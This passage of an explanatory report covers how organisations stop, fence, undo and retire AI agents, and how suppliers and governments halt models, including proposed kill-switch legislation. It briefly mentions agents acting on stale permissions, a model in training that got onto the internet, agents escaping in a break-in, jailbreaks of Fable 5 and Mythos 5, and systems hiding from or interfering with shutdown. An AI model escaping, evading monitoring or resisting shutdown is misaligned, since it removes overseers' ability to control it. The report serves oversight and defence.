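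Next, the technician sets up the fence at the payment gateway. The wholesaler can't change the bank's software, but all its payments leave through this gateway, which is its own program. Each payment request carries the version number of the permission it relies on. The invoice agent has been working under version 7, so the technician withdraws that version and sets the gateway to refuse anything that relies on it. From 14:15 the gateway rejects the agent's drafts, tomorrow's scheduled payments and any request that the currency agent makes on the invoice agent's behalf.

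The gateway has to check the version at the moment it sends a payment. An agent that checks its own permission at 14:07 and pays at 14:16 would be acting on old information. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a study of how agents behave when their permission ends, found that notices and status checks helped agents follow the rules, but concluded that the receiving service still has to check for itself because permission can end after the agent's last check.

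One fence is rarely enough. The invoice agent also writes emails to suppliers, so the mail server needs a fence too. Once both are in place, the agent can do little further harm, and the technician has time to copy its memory and records before shutting it down. In a fraud case, investigators will want to see what the agent read.

### Settling what has already left

The wholesaler now asks the bank about the 25 payments. The bank has completed 16 and agrees to withdraw 6 that it has not yet processed. It has no answer for the other 3. The connection dropped while the agent was sending them, so the gateway recorded a timeout.

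A timeout leaves the outcome of a payment unknown, so paying again could pay the supplier twice. Each payment should carry a unique reference that lets the bank recognise a repeat. If the agent used such references, staff can safely resend each payment with the same one, as long as the account number is right. If it didn't, they should treat the 3 payments as possibly made and wait for the bank. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also recommends keeping unknown outcomes on record, so that later decisions can allow for money that may already have gone. For example, the wholesaler shouldn't count that money as available for other payments.

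The currency agent had paid 4 of its 10 invoices before the fence took effect, and the gateway blocks the other 6. The agent can keep running because it also makes payments for the purchasing department under a separate permission. If purchasing had independently approved one of the 6, that payment could go ahead, but only after the system had replaced the old permission with the new one in its records. Zhu and Wang require the new permission to cover exactly the same remaining work, so that the withdrawn agent's wider powers can't carry over.

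Stopping these payments doesn't remove bad information that the currency agent has already read. The agent may have copied the fraudster's account number into its list of suppliers and could use it again next week. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem in a smart home, where a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. The assistant had already sent 7 wrong lamp commands when an alarm came 15 seconds after it started work. Blocking the schedule at its source then prevented none of the 13 that followed, because the assistant had already read it.

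Blocking every device command stopped the 13 wrong ones but also stopped 10 from an unrelated agent. Zhan and colleagues' system recorded what each agent had read and stopped only the affected agents, which blocked all 13 wrong commands and let all 10 unrelated ones through. They were testing their own system, and this comparison averaged only five runs, but the reasoning applies to the wholesaler. The wholesaler should search the currency agent's data for the wrong account number, which is much easier with a log of what the invoice agent passed on.

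Such a log may be incomplete. *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that a shutdown based on poor records may have to interrupt unrelated tasks, and that no shutdown can stop work outside the operator's control. If the currency agent belonged to another company, the wholesaler could only ask that company to stop it.

### Compensating for what went wrong

Of the 20 completed payments, 2 went to the fraudster. The wholesaler can't erase those payments, so it needs compensating actions to offset them. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) tried to automate such actions in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. Their software logs every tool an agent uses and pairs each tool with one that offsets it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". The software also needs to know where to find the details, such as the booking reference.

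When a step fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it uses a language model to find another way to do the same thing. If that also fails, it undoes all the completed steps in reverse order, so that it cancels each step before the earlier ones it depended on. It then reports what it has done to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to work out its own recovery.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The table shows the share of tasks in which each system either completed the task or correctly passed the customer to a person.

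| Tasks | Plain agent | SagaLLM, a rival that plans the whole task first | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Shop | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Phone company | 45% | 100% | 99% |

RAC did about as well as SagaLLM on these figures. But RAC completed 99% of the phone company's tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2% and mostly avoided failure by not attempting them.

The team added a harder test that is closer to a shutdown. An agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was always rejected, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in 2 of 3 attempts, SagaLLM in 1, and the plain agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but they show that automatic undoing can fail even on a simple case.

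Perera and colleagues argue that recovery should not depend on a language model's reasoning, but in most of their tests, including the group booking, a language model chose the compensating actions. RAC also lets developers specify these actions by hand, and the wholesaler should do so for anything involving money.

The wholesaler would also need to limit what it undoes. RAC currently reverses everything, which makes sense when a trip has fallen through but would be a mistake here, since 18 of the 20 payments are correct. For the 2 wrong payments, the agent did four things:

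| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the supplier's account number | Restore the old number | Copies in other systems |
| Paid the fraudster | Ask the bank to recover the money, and pay the real supplier | The loss, if the fraudster has moved the money |
| Marked the invoice as paid | Reopen it | Nothing, if the log shows both entries |
| Emailed a payment notice to the fraudster | None | The fraudster knows the invoice number and amount |

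Strict reverse order would be risky in this case. The agent changed the account number first, so the wholesaler would restore it last, and until then an employee could pay the fraudster by hand. The wholesaler should restore the account number first.

Nobody can undo the email, because a compensating action can't make someone forget what they have read. RAC deals badly with such cases. When it can't find a compensating tool, it assumes the original action had no effect that needs undoing. Perera and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that treating every such action as an error would block harmless ones like printing. But the email would then be missing from the wholesaler's list of things to deal with. Before launch, a company should mark each of the agent's tools as harmless, reversible by a named action, or final.

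### Handing the remaining work to people

Once the gateway has blocked everything it can and the bank has replied, staff have 97 items to handle: 50 untouched invoices, 30 drafts, 6 payments the bank withdrew, 6 from the currency agent and 5 scheduled ones. At ten minutes each, that is about 16 hours of work. Two people could finish by the end of the next day if they start that afternoon with the 5 payments due in the morning.

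The staff may take the amounts from the drafts, but should take the account numbers from a copy of the supplier list that predates the fraudulent email. Otherwise, they could send the same payments the company has just blocked.

Every item needs one owner from this point. An invoice can be paid twice if two people pick it up, or if an employee pays it while the bank is still processing it. A list is enough, with a name beside each of the 97 items and a warning not to touch the 3 unknown payments. Staff should also tell the affected suppliers which payments are late and that any further message from the agent is not genuine.

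### Checking that the agent has really stopped

The technician could now report that the agent has stopped, but "stopped" could mean several things. Zhu and Wang propose a precise condition they call quiescence. An agent's authority is quiescent when it can no longer cause new actions and the company has accounted for every action that a receiving system accepted before its fence went up.

Quiescence only rules out further unexpected effects from the withdrawn authority. Money already in the banking system may still be moving, and other agents may continue to act under their own permissions. The suppliers may still be waiting for their money, and the fraudster may still have some of it.

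The check can end in one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | In the wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Not quiescent | Something can still act, or the company knows of an action that it has not accounted for | 14:10: the gateway has no fence yet and the currency agent still holds requests |
| Indeterminate | No known problem, but some evidence is missing | 14:45: the fences are up, but nobody knows whether the bank received 3 payments |
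| Quiescent | Every route is closed and every earlier action accounted for | 16:20: the bank has found 1 of the 3 and blocked the references of the other 2 |

With the bank's answer, 21 payments have gone through and staff have 99 items instead of 97.

The verdict "indeterminate" is the most useful of the three. Without it, a technician who has heard nothing from the bank by six o'clock would probably write "stopped". Zhu and Wang don't allow silence or elapsed time to turn an uncertain result into a good one. A deadline helps only if the receiving system enforces it, for example if the bank refuses any request more than an hour old. The company may accept an indeterminate result, but it should record it as indeterminate.

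Messages in transit are easy to miss. The currency agent could correctly report that it has nothing waiting, and the gateway could correctly report the same a second later, while a request is travelling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give each handover a unique number and count it as closed only when the receiver has accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.

In the late-action tests mentioned earlier, which belong to a set of 17 cases on a local system, a separate program first reported that it had scheduled an action. The test then cancelled the work, and the program confirmed the cancellation before presenting the action anyway. What happened next depended on the controls in place:

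| Controls | Late actions accepted | Late actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | 0 |
| Cancellation, with authority withdrawn at its source | 1 | 0 |
| Cancellation, with authority withdrawn and a fence | 0 | 2 |
| The same, after the system restarted | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with a program that had loaded the old permissions before the withdrawal | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows used the same action and order of events, so the difference comes from the fence. The system returned "indeterminate" in both cases where evidence was missing. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

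Zhu and Wang designed both the method and the test. A system built to reject old permissions will reject them if its software works, and the results show that it does, including after a crash.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that many companies would struggle to meet:

- The company has a complete list of the places the agent's authority could reach.
- Every action that matters passes a fence, with no way round it.
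- The receiving systems keep accurate records of what they accepted before the fence.
- Each handover has its own number, and nobody can alter or lose the records.

The wholesaler would fail the second condition if the agent had ever saved a password for the bank's website, because a payment made there would bypass the gateway. If another company's system has no fence, no reliable expiry and no way to check which requests it has accepted, no amount of checking can justify the verdict "quiescent". Most businesses deal with at least one such system. They can still use the three verdicts, with "indeterminate" as the correct one for that part of the work.

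The final record should show when someone ordered the stop, when the authority ended and when each fence went up. It should list each of the 120 items with its outcome, owner and evidence, such as the bank's confirmation. The wholesaler should look closely at anything that went through between 14:08 and 14:15 to judge how quickly it needs to install a fence next time.

### Retiring an agent for good

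If the wholesaler decides not to restart the agent, it also has to remove the accounts and connections that a suspended agent would keep, because an intruder could use them unnoticed.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. Retiring an agent lets a company end all its access and keep the evidence of what it did. If the company deletes the agent's account instead, the payment log may show that an unknown user sent £40,000 to a supplier, and nobody will be able to tell which agent that was or who approved its powers.

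The records to keep include the agent's instructions, its model version, its list of tools and permissions, its log, and the names of the people who approved it. The wholesaler should also ask the supplier what copies it holds, such as conversation histories, and when it will delete them. Tax and accounting law usually requires a company to keep payment records for several years.

Privacy law can conflict with keeping records, because the GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their data. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing large numbers of agents, leaves the conflict between erasure and financial record-keeping to future work. The GDPR partly resolves it by letting a company keep data that the law requires it to keep or that it needs for legal claims. The wholesaler can keep a sole trader's invoices but may have to delete the chatty emails that the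 agent stored alongside them.

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve everything that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation, even if the company would normally delete it. The fraud makes a hold likely because the wholesaler may want to sue, claim on its insurance or help the police. Somebody should ask the company's lawyers before a technician deletes anything. Routine deletion also needs to stop, or logs that are erased after 30 days will be lost while the lawyers are still reviewing the case. The hold should cover the supplier's copies and last until the lawyers lift it.

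The leftover accounts take the longest to find. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), many organisations give agents service accounts, which are logins for software rather than people. Developers create them, write the passwords into configuration files and give them permanent permissions that nobody reviews. The wholesaler has to look for every copy of the agent's login, including the one in the scheduler, and for anything the agent set up itself, such as a mail-forwarding rule.

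The same book recommends credentials that last only minutes and renew automatically. To retire an agent that uses them, the company stops the renewals, and any forgotten copy of the credentials soon expires. It is too late for the wholesaler to do this with its old agent, but it can do it with the replacement.

Some access belongs to individual people, so if the employee who connected the agent to the bank has left, nobody may know who can end the connection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international report, advises organisations to decide whether credentials expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh approval when an agent keeps running after the session in which a person authorised it. A company with such a rule can find the responsible person in the register without searching old emails.

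Removing the agent does not correct the work it did. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on the after-effects of failed AI systems, argues that biased decisions and dependent workflows can outlast the system that caused them. It proposes a retirement procedure that requires evidence for each step, so that filing a form isn't enough. For the wholesaler, this means checking every account number the agent changed, since there may have been earlier fraudulent emails.

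It also makes sense to disable the agent's accounts some time before deleting them and to set an alarm for any attempt to use them. An attempt three weeks later may come from an intruder or from a forgotten monthly report. The wholesaler should keep the disabled accounts at least until it has finished its year-end bookkeeping, because jobs that run only once a year will try to log in then.

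## When the supplier or the government stops the model

The building-supplies wholesaler could choose when to stop its agent and what to close off first. A deployer loses both choices if the supplier withdraws the model its agent runs on. In 2026, suppliers gave months of notice in some cases and none in others. Members of the US Congress also introduced bills that would let the government order a halt or set standards for controlling AI.

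### How Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive under export control law at 5:21pm Eastern time on a Friday. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the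 law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls in this way.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to 9to5Mac, an official told the news site Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got round the safeguards. The government had also tried to stop the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could do it. Anthropic ran those tests itself and stood to benefit from that result, but other researchers could repeat them.

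On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, between 18 and 19 days after the order, and the company said it would restore the model to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Subscribers also got fewer days of included use than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple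 return to normal. A deployer should therefore test a restored model again before giving it back its old tasks.

The harm to customers was probably modest. They had access to the model for only three days, so few companies could have rebuilt an important process around it, and Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The same order would have done much more damage if companies had relied on the model for a year.

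### Two decisions by OpenAI

In September OpenAI paused some of its own work without notice, after the incident in which a model in training got onto the internet. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Tools let a model run code, search the web or act in other systems, so an agent without them can only write text. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

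Deployers needed to know whether "tool-based use" included their own agents. It probably didn't, since news reports mentioned no customers losing access. OpenAI's earlier pause, after the Hugging Face break-in, had covered models running in the clusters it uses for its own research. But the September wording was broad, and a similar decision about customers' agents would stop all of them at once.

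The other decision concerned Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted. It also withheld future models, including its new flagship, Astra.

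There may have been a commercial motive too. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, says the move strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Anthropic had already cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 after news that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. A deployer whose product competes with its supplier's, or that might sell itself to a rival, risks losing access to the model however well the model works.

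Cursor's customers could get around the cut-off by using other companies' models, including Grok 4.5, which SpaceX's AI division had developed with Cursor. They could also buy access from OpenAI directly and enter their own key, the code that identifies a paying customer. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on models that Cursor supplies, so a personal key could not replace them.

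The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new cut-off date, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, according to Clubic's French news report *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Cursor, now called Grok Build, offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement contains stronger protections on how customers use the models, but neither company has published the details. Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build* gives much the same account.

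Going by the August notice, developers went without new OpenAI models in Cursor for about three months but kept the old ones. Some must have spent the autumn moving to other tools because of a deadline that OpenAI then dropped. They were still right to prepare, since OpenAI kept the deadline until the day it was due.

### Announced retirements

Suppliers shut down most models on a date they announced long before. OpenAI said on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December. It usually gives six months' notice for generally available models, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for system administrators. On the shutdown date, the models and any versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working for programs that call them by name.

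Google sends requests for some retired models to newer ones instead of returning an error. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that it has done this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash since 1 December. The deployer's program keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost can change. An error is inconvenient but easy to notice. A deployer that missed Google's announcement could run an untested model for weeks without knowing.

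When a supplier stops a model, it names a replacement, which may cost more. Suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 mini to sort letters, sending it a billion tokens a month and getting 100 million back. At 1 December prices, this would cost $450 a month. GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, would cost $1,500, but GPT-6 Luna would cost $150, so it makes sense to test Luna first.

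Some settings also change, so a program that uses GPT-5's "minimal" reasoning setting has to switch to another. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 itself changed from GPT-6.1 Sol in mid-November to GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December, so a company that tested early might want to test again.

| Case | Notice | What stopped | What customers could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | None | Both models, for everyone, for 18 days or more | Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models |
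| OpenAI's pause, September | None | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Apparently everything they had before |
| Cursor, August to December | 76 days | Supply of new OpenAI models; the full cut-off never happened | The existing OpenAI models, other companies' models, or their own key |
| GPT-5 and o3, December | Six months | The models, permanently | Newer models, at different prices |

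### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives that would give the government specific authority to order such a halt. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

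The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company falls under it only if it does all of the following:

- It runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
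- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Under these conditions, the bill could cover a large software company that sells a product built on another company's model. It might not cover a developer that only publishes its model for download, because nobody uses the model through the developer's service. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how developers release their models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, would write the rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

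Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. That term has four parts:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
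- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Structured testing does not count as a covered incident. If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action.

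The bill covers the two events that prompted it less clearly than its sponsors suggest. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak caused no deaths or large losses, and the model was doing what its users asked, so it probably would not have counted as a covered incident. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, and lawyers could argue over whether the exemption for testing still applied once the agents had escaped. Loss of control, however, requires no minimum harm, so an agent that disobeys an operator's instruction in a hospital could qualify even if nobody was hurt.

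The bill describes milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary would only have to consider whether to require companies to be able to take these steps, and whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, so the final rules could end up not requiring a backup.

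A company that breaks the law could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaching the section on emergency orders. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

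The bill would give deployers that depend on the model little protection. The company would have to tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them "to the extent practicable", but the bill sets no minimum notice and no compensation. Only the company could appeal, so a hospital that relied on the model to run its transport bookings could not challenge the order. The bill also sets no maximum length for an order and no procedure for ending one, so deployers could not know how long an outage to plan for.

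Two other proposals are less sweeping or less developed. ITPro reports that the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. The AI Emergency Button Act has two versions. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House on 24 September.

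In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). None of the three proposals was law in early October, when ITPro expected it could be months before the president signed one.

### Who should be able to switch off a model?

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that no US law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Suppliers can usually already shut down models that run on their own computers, as Anthropic showed in June when it removed two models on the day of the order. But suppliers can be wrong about their controls, and OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed in September, so it would be useful to require suppliers to maintain a kill switch and prove that it works.

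The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Most of the criticism concerns a different question, whether the Secretary of Homeland Security should be able to order a shutdown.

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) find it dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act answers the first question by naming the Secretary. It answers the other two more loosely, because it defines lost control broadly and lets the Secretary choose the measure.

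Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears abuse of the power and calls a government kill switch over any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. A proposal for an internet kill switch failed in 2010, partly because of similar worries about free speech. But the government has already shown that it can use export control law to halt a model without publishing its evidence. The Kill Switch Act would improve the position of suppliers by adding a defined trigger, a report to Congress and court review. It would leave the export controls in place, though, so a government could still use them to avoid the new limits.

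Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The bill meets only part of that standard, because the Secretary would not have to give the company written reasons or show it the evidence. Requiring both would add very little burden.

Thierer also doubts that the government could act fast enough, and the reporting deadline partly supports him. A company could take 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary would then have to consult two other officials. In a fast incident like the one at Hugging Face, the company's own alarms and automatic stops would matter much more than the government's power. That power would be most useful against a company that refuses to stop a system or keeps underestimating the danger.

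An agent that uses a hosted model stops making new decisions when the supplier stops the model, even if the agent has broken into other companies' computers. Actions it has already queued could still go through, and an agent that had copied the model could carry on. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres everywhere, so someone would have to find all of it before they could shut it down, which is true of models that people have downloaded.

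Thierer also warns that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop trying to do better, and that American rules would not bind Chinese developers. The first could happen, but companies could still compete by advertising a faster or better-tested shutdown. The second is partly right. The bill's definition of a covered company doesn't depend on nationality, so a Chinese supplier could qualify, but US officials would have trouble enforcing an order against it.

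Gartner and several security companies have commented on the risks to customers. Gartner warns against depending on one supplier and points out that even an order short of a shutdown can stop a business process, for example if the supplier has to remove a tool or limit how many requests each customer sends. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more exposed because they tend to depend on the same few models. He still favours a basic legal standard because it would let customers check a supplier's controls instead of relying on its promises. Most of these companies sell security products, and Gartner sells advice, so they benefit when customers worry, but the events of June support their basic warning.

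Supporters reply that companies will use AI more boldly if there is a reliable way to stop it. That is plausible for a hospital choosing a supplier, but the hospital will also want to know what happens to its patients when someone stops the model. Congress could help deployers most by requiring any shutdown order to address the backup, rather than leaving it as something the Secretary considers. An order could, for example, leave an earlier version running for hospitals and emergency services unless that version is dangerous too.

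### What to put in the contract

A deployer can start by asking for a fixed notice period before the supplier ends the contract or retires a model. Six months is a reasonable request, since OpenAI already gives that for retirements. The clause should also cover a change of ownership on either side, which is where Cursor's 76 days came from. The deployer can ask to keep using existing models during the notice period and to take its logs, prompts and training data afterwards. It should ask for these in files it can open without the supplier's software.

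A contract can't make a supplier ignore a government order, but it can require the supplier to tell the deployer within an hour, pass on as much of the order as the law allows, refund unused fees and let the deployer end the contract if the halt lasts more than, say, two weeks. The refund won't cover much of the loss. If a company pays $3,000 a month for a model that handles work worth $100,000, a full refund for 18 days comes to about $1,800.

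Small customers usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but they can read what those terms say about notice before building anything important on the model, and they can check the supplier's page of retirement dates. A customer that gets a model through another company's product, as Cursor's users did, has no contract with the supplier and needs to ask the product's maker what happens if the supplier stops providing the model.

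European law may help a customer that wants to leave. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have been able to switch provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, and from January 2027 providers can't charge them for switching. But The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that nobody has ruled on whether these rules cover access to AI models. The rules also don't help a customer whose supplier ends the service.

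Gartner expects clients and insurers to ask what happens if the AI supplier has to shut down. If the deployer's customer contracts include a clause that suspends promised delivery times during a safety halt, the clause should expressly cover halts ordered by the supplier or a government. Clients may accept the clause more easily if the deployer can show them the results of its last fallback rehearsal.

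Greenberg Traurig also asks whether businesses need to know the nationality of the people who use their AI tools, a question many will not have considered. Knowing this would not have helped an ordinary customer in June, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. But the first customers to get Mythos 5 back were US organisations that the government had approved, so a deployer that can show who its users are might regain access sooner after a similar order. Checking passports would be excessive for most businesses, though, and would risk unlawful discrimination if done badly.

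### A second supplier or a model of one's own

Only some of the fallbacks compared earlier protect against a halt from outside. In June, an older model from the same supplier would have been enough, but access to Fable 5 through a second cloud company would not have been, because the order removed the model everywhere.

A second supplier covers more cases, but it might not help if the government acted against a whole class of models. Anthropic argued in June that if the government used the standard applied to Fable 5 everywhere, it would halt nearly all new models from the leading developers. If so, an older second model would be safer for a deployer than the newest one.

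The remaining option is for the deployer to run an open model, which anyone may download, on computers it controls. No supplier can retire the model or cancel it after a takeover, and an order to stop a hosted service would not affect it. But the deployer has to buy or rent the computers, employ someone to run them, and fix the model's faults itself. It also loses the supplier's monitoring for misuse, and it needs a tested way to stop the system in an emergency because nobody else can.

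| Arrangement | Helps when | Does not help when |
|---|---|---|
| Notice clause | The supplier ends the contract or retires the model | A government orders an immediate halt |
| Older model, same supplier | An order or fault affects only the newest model | The supplier leaves, or retires the older model too |
| Same model, another cloud | One cloud company has an outage | Anyone withdraws the model itself |
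| Second supplier | One supplier or its model is unavailable | An order covers both models |
| Model on own computers | A supplier withdraws, or a government stops a hosted service | The deployer lacks the machines or staff to run it |

A company whose agent drafts marketing emails can manage with an older model and a note of the retirement dates. The benefits office has more to lose, so it should pay for a second supplier and keep its trained staff. Hosting a model makes most sense for a simple task that must not stop, such as sorting urgent letters from routine ones, because a small model can do that on modest machines.

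### When the model disappears

Losing its model affects an agent much as ending its program does. If the wholesaler's agent had run on Fable 5, it could not have read any more invoices after that Friday evening, but its scheduled payments would still have gone out. Its program might also have kept calling the unavailable model every minute.

The wholesaler should therefore withdraw the agent's authority on the first evening, as it would if it had stopped the agent itself. Otherwise staff might pay the waiting invoices by hand during the 18 days, and the program might pay them again when the model is available on 1 July. Once the model is back, the agent should go through the usual restart approval and start from an up-to-date list of open work.

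Developers also need to decide before launch how a program will respond to an error. If a fraud check can't reach its model, a badly written program may treat the lack of a warning as a pass and approve every payment. The safer default is to hold the payments for a person to review, unless the delay could hurt someone.

If the supplier only slows the model down, the agent should do the most urgent tasks first, as staff do when they take over. The benefits office has to build that order into the agent beforehand, or the agent might spend the morning on reminder letters while urgent tasks wait.
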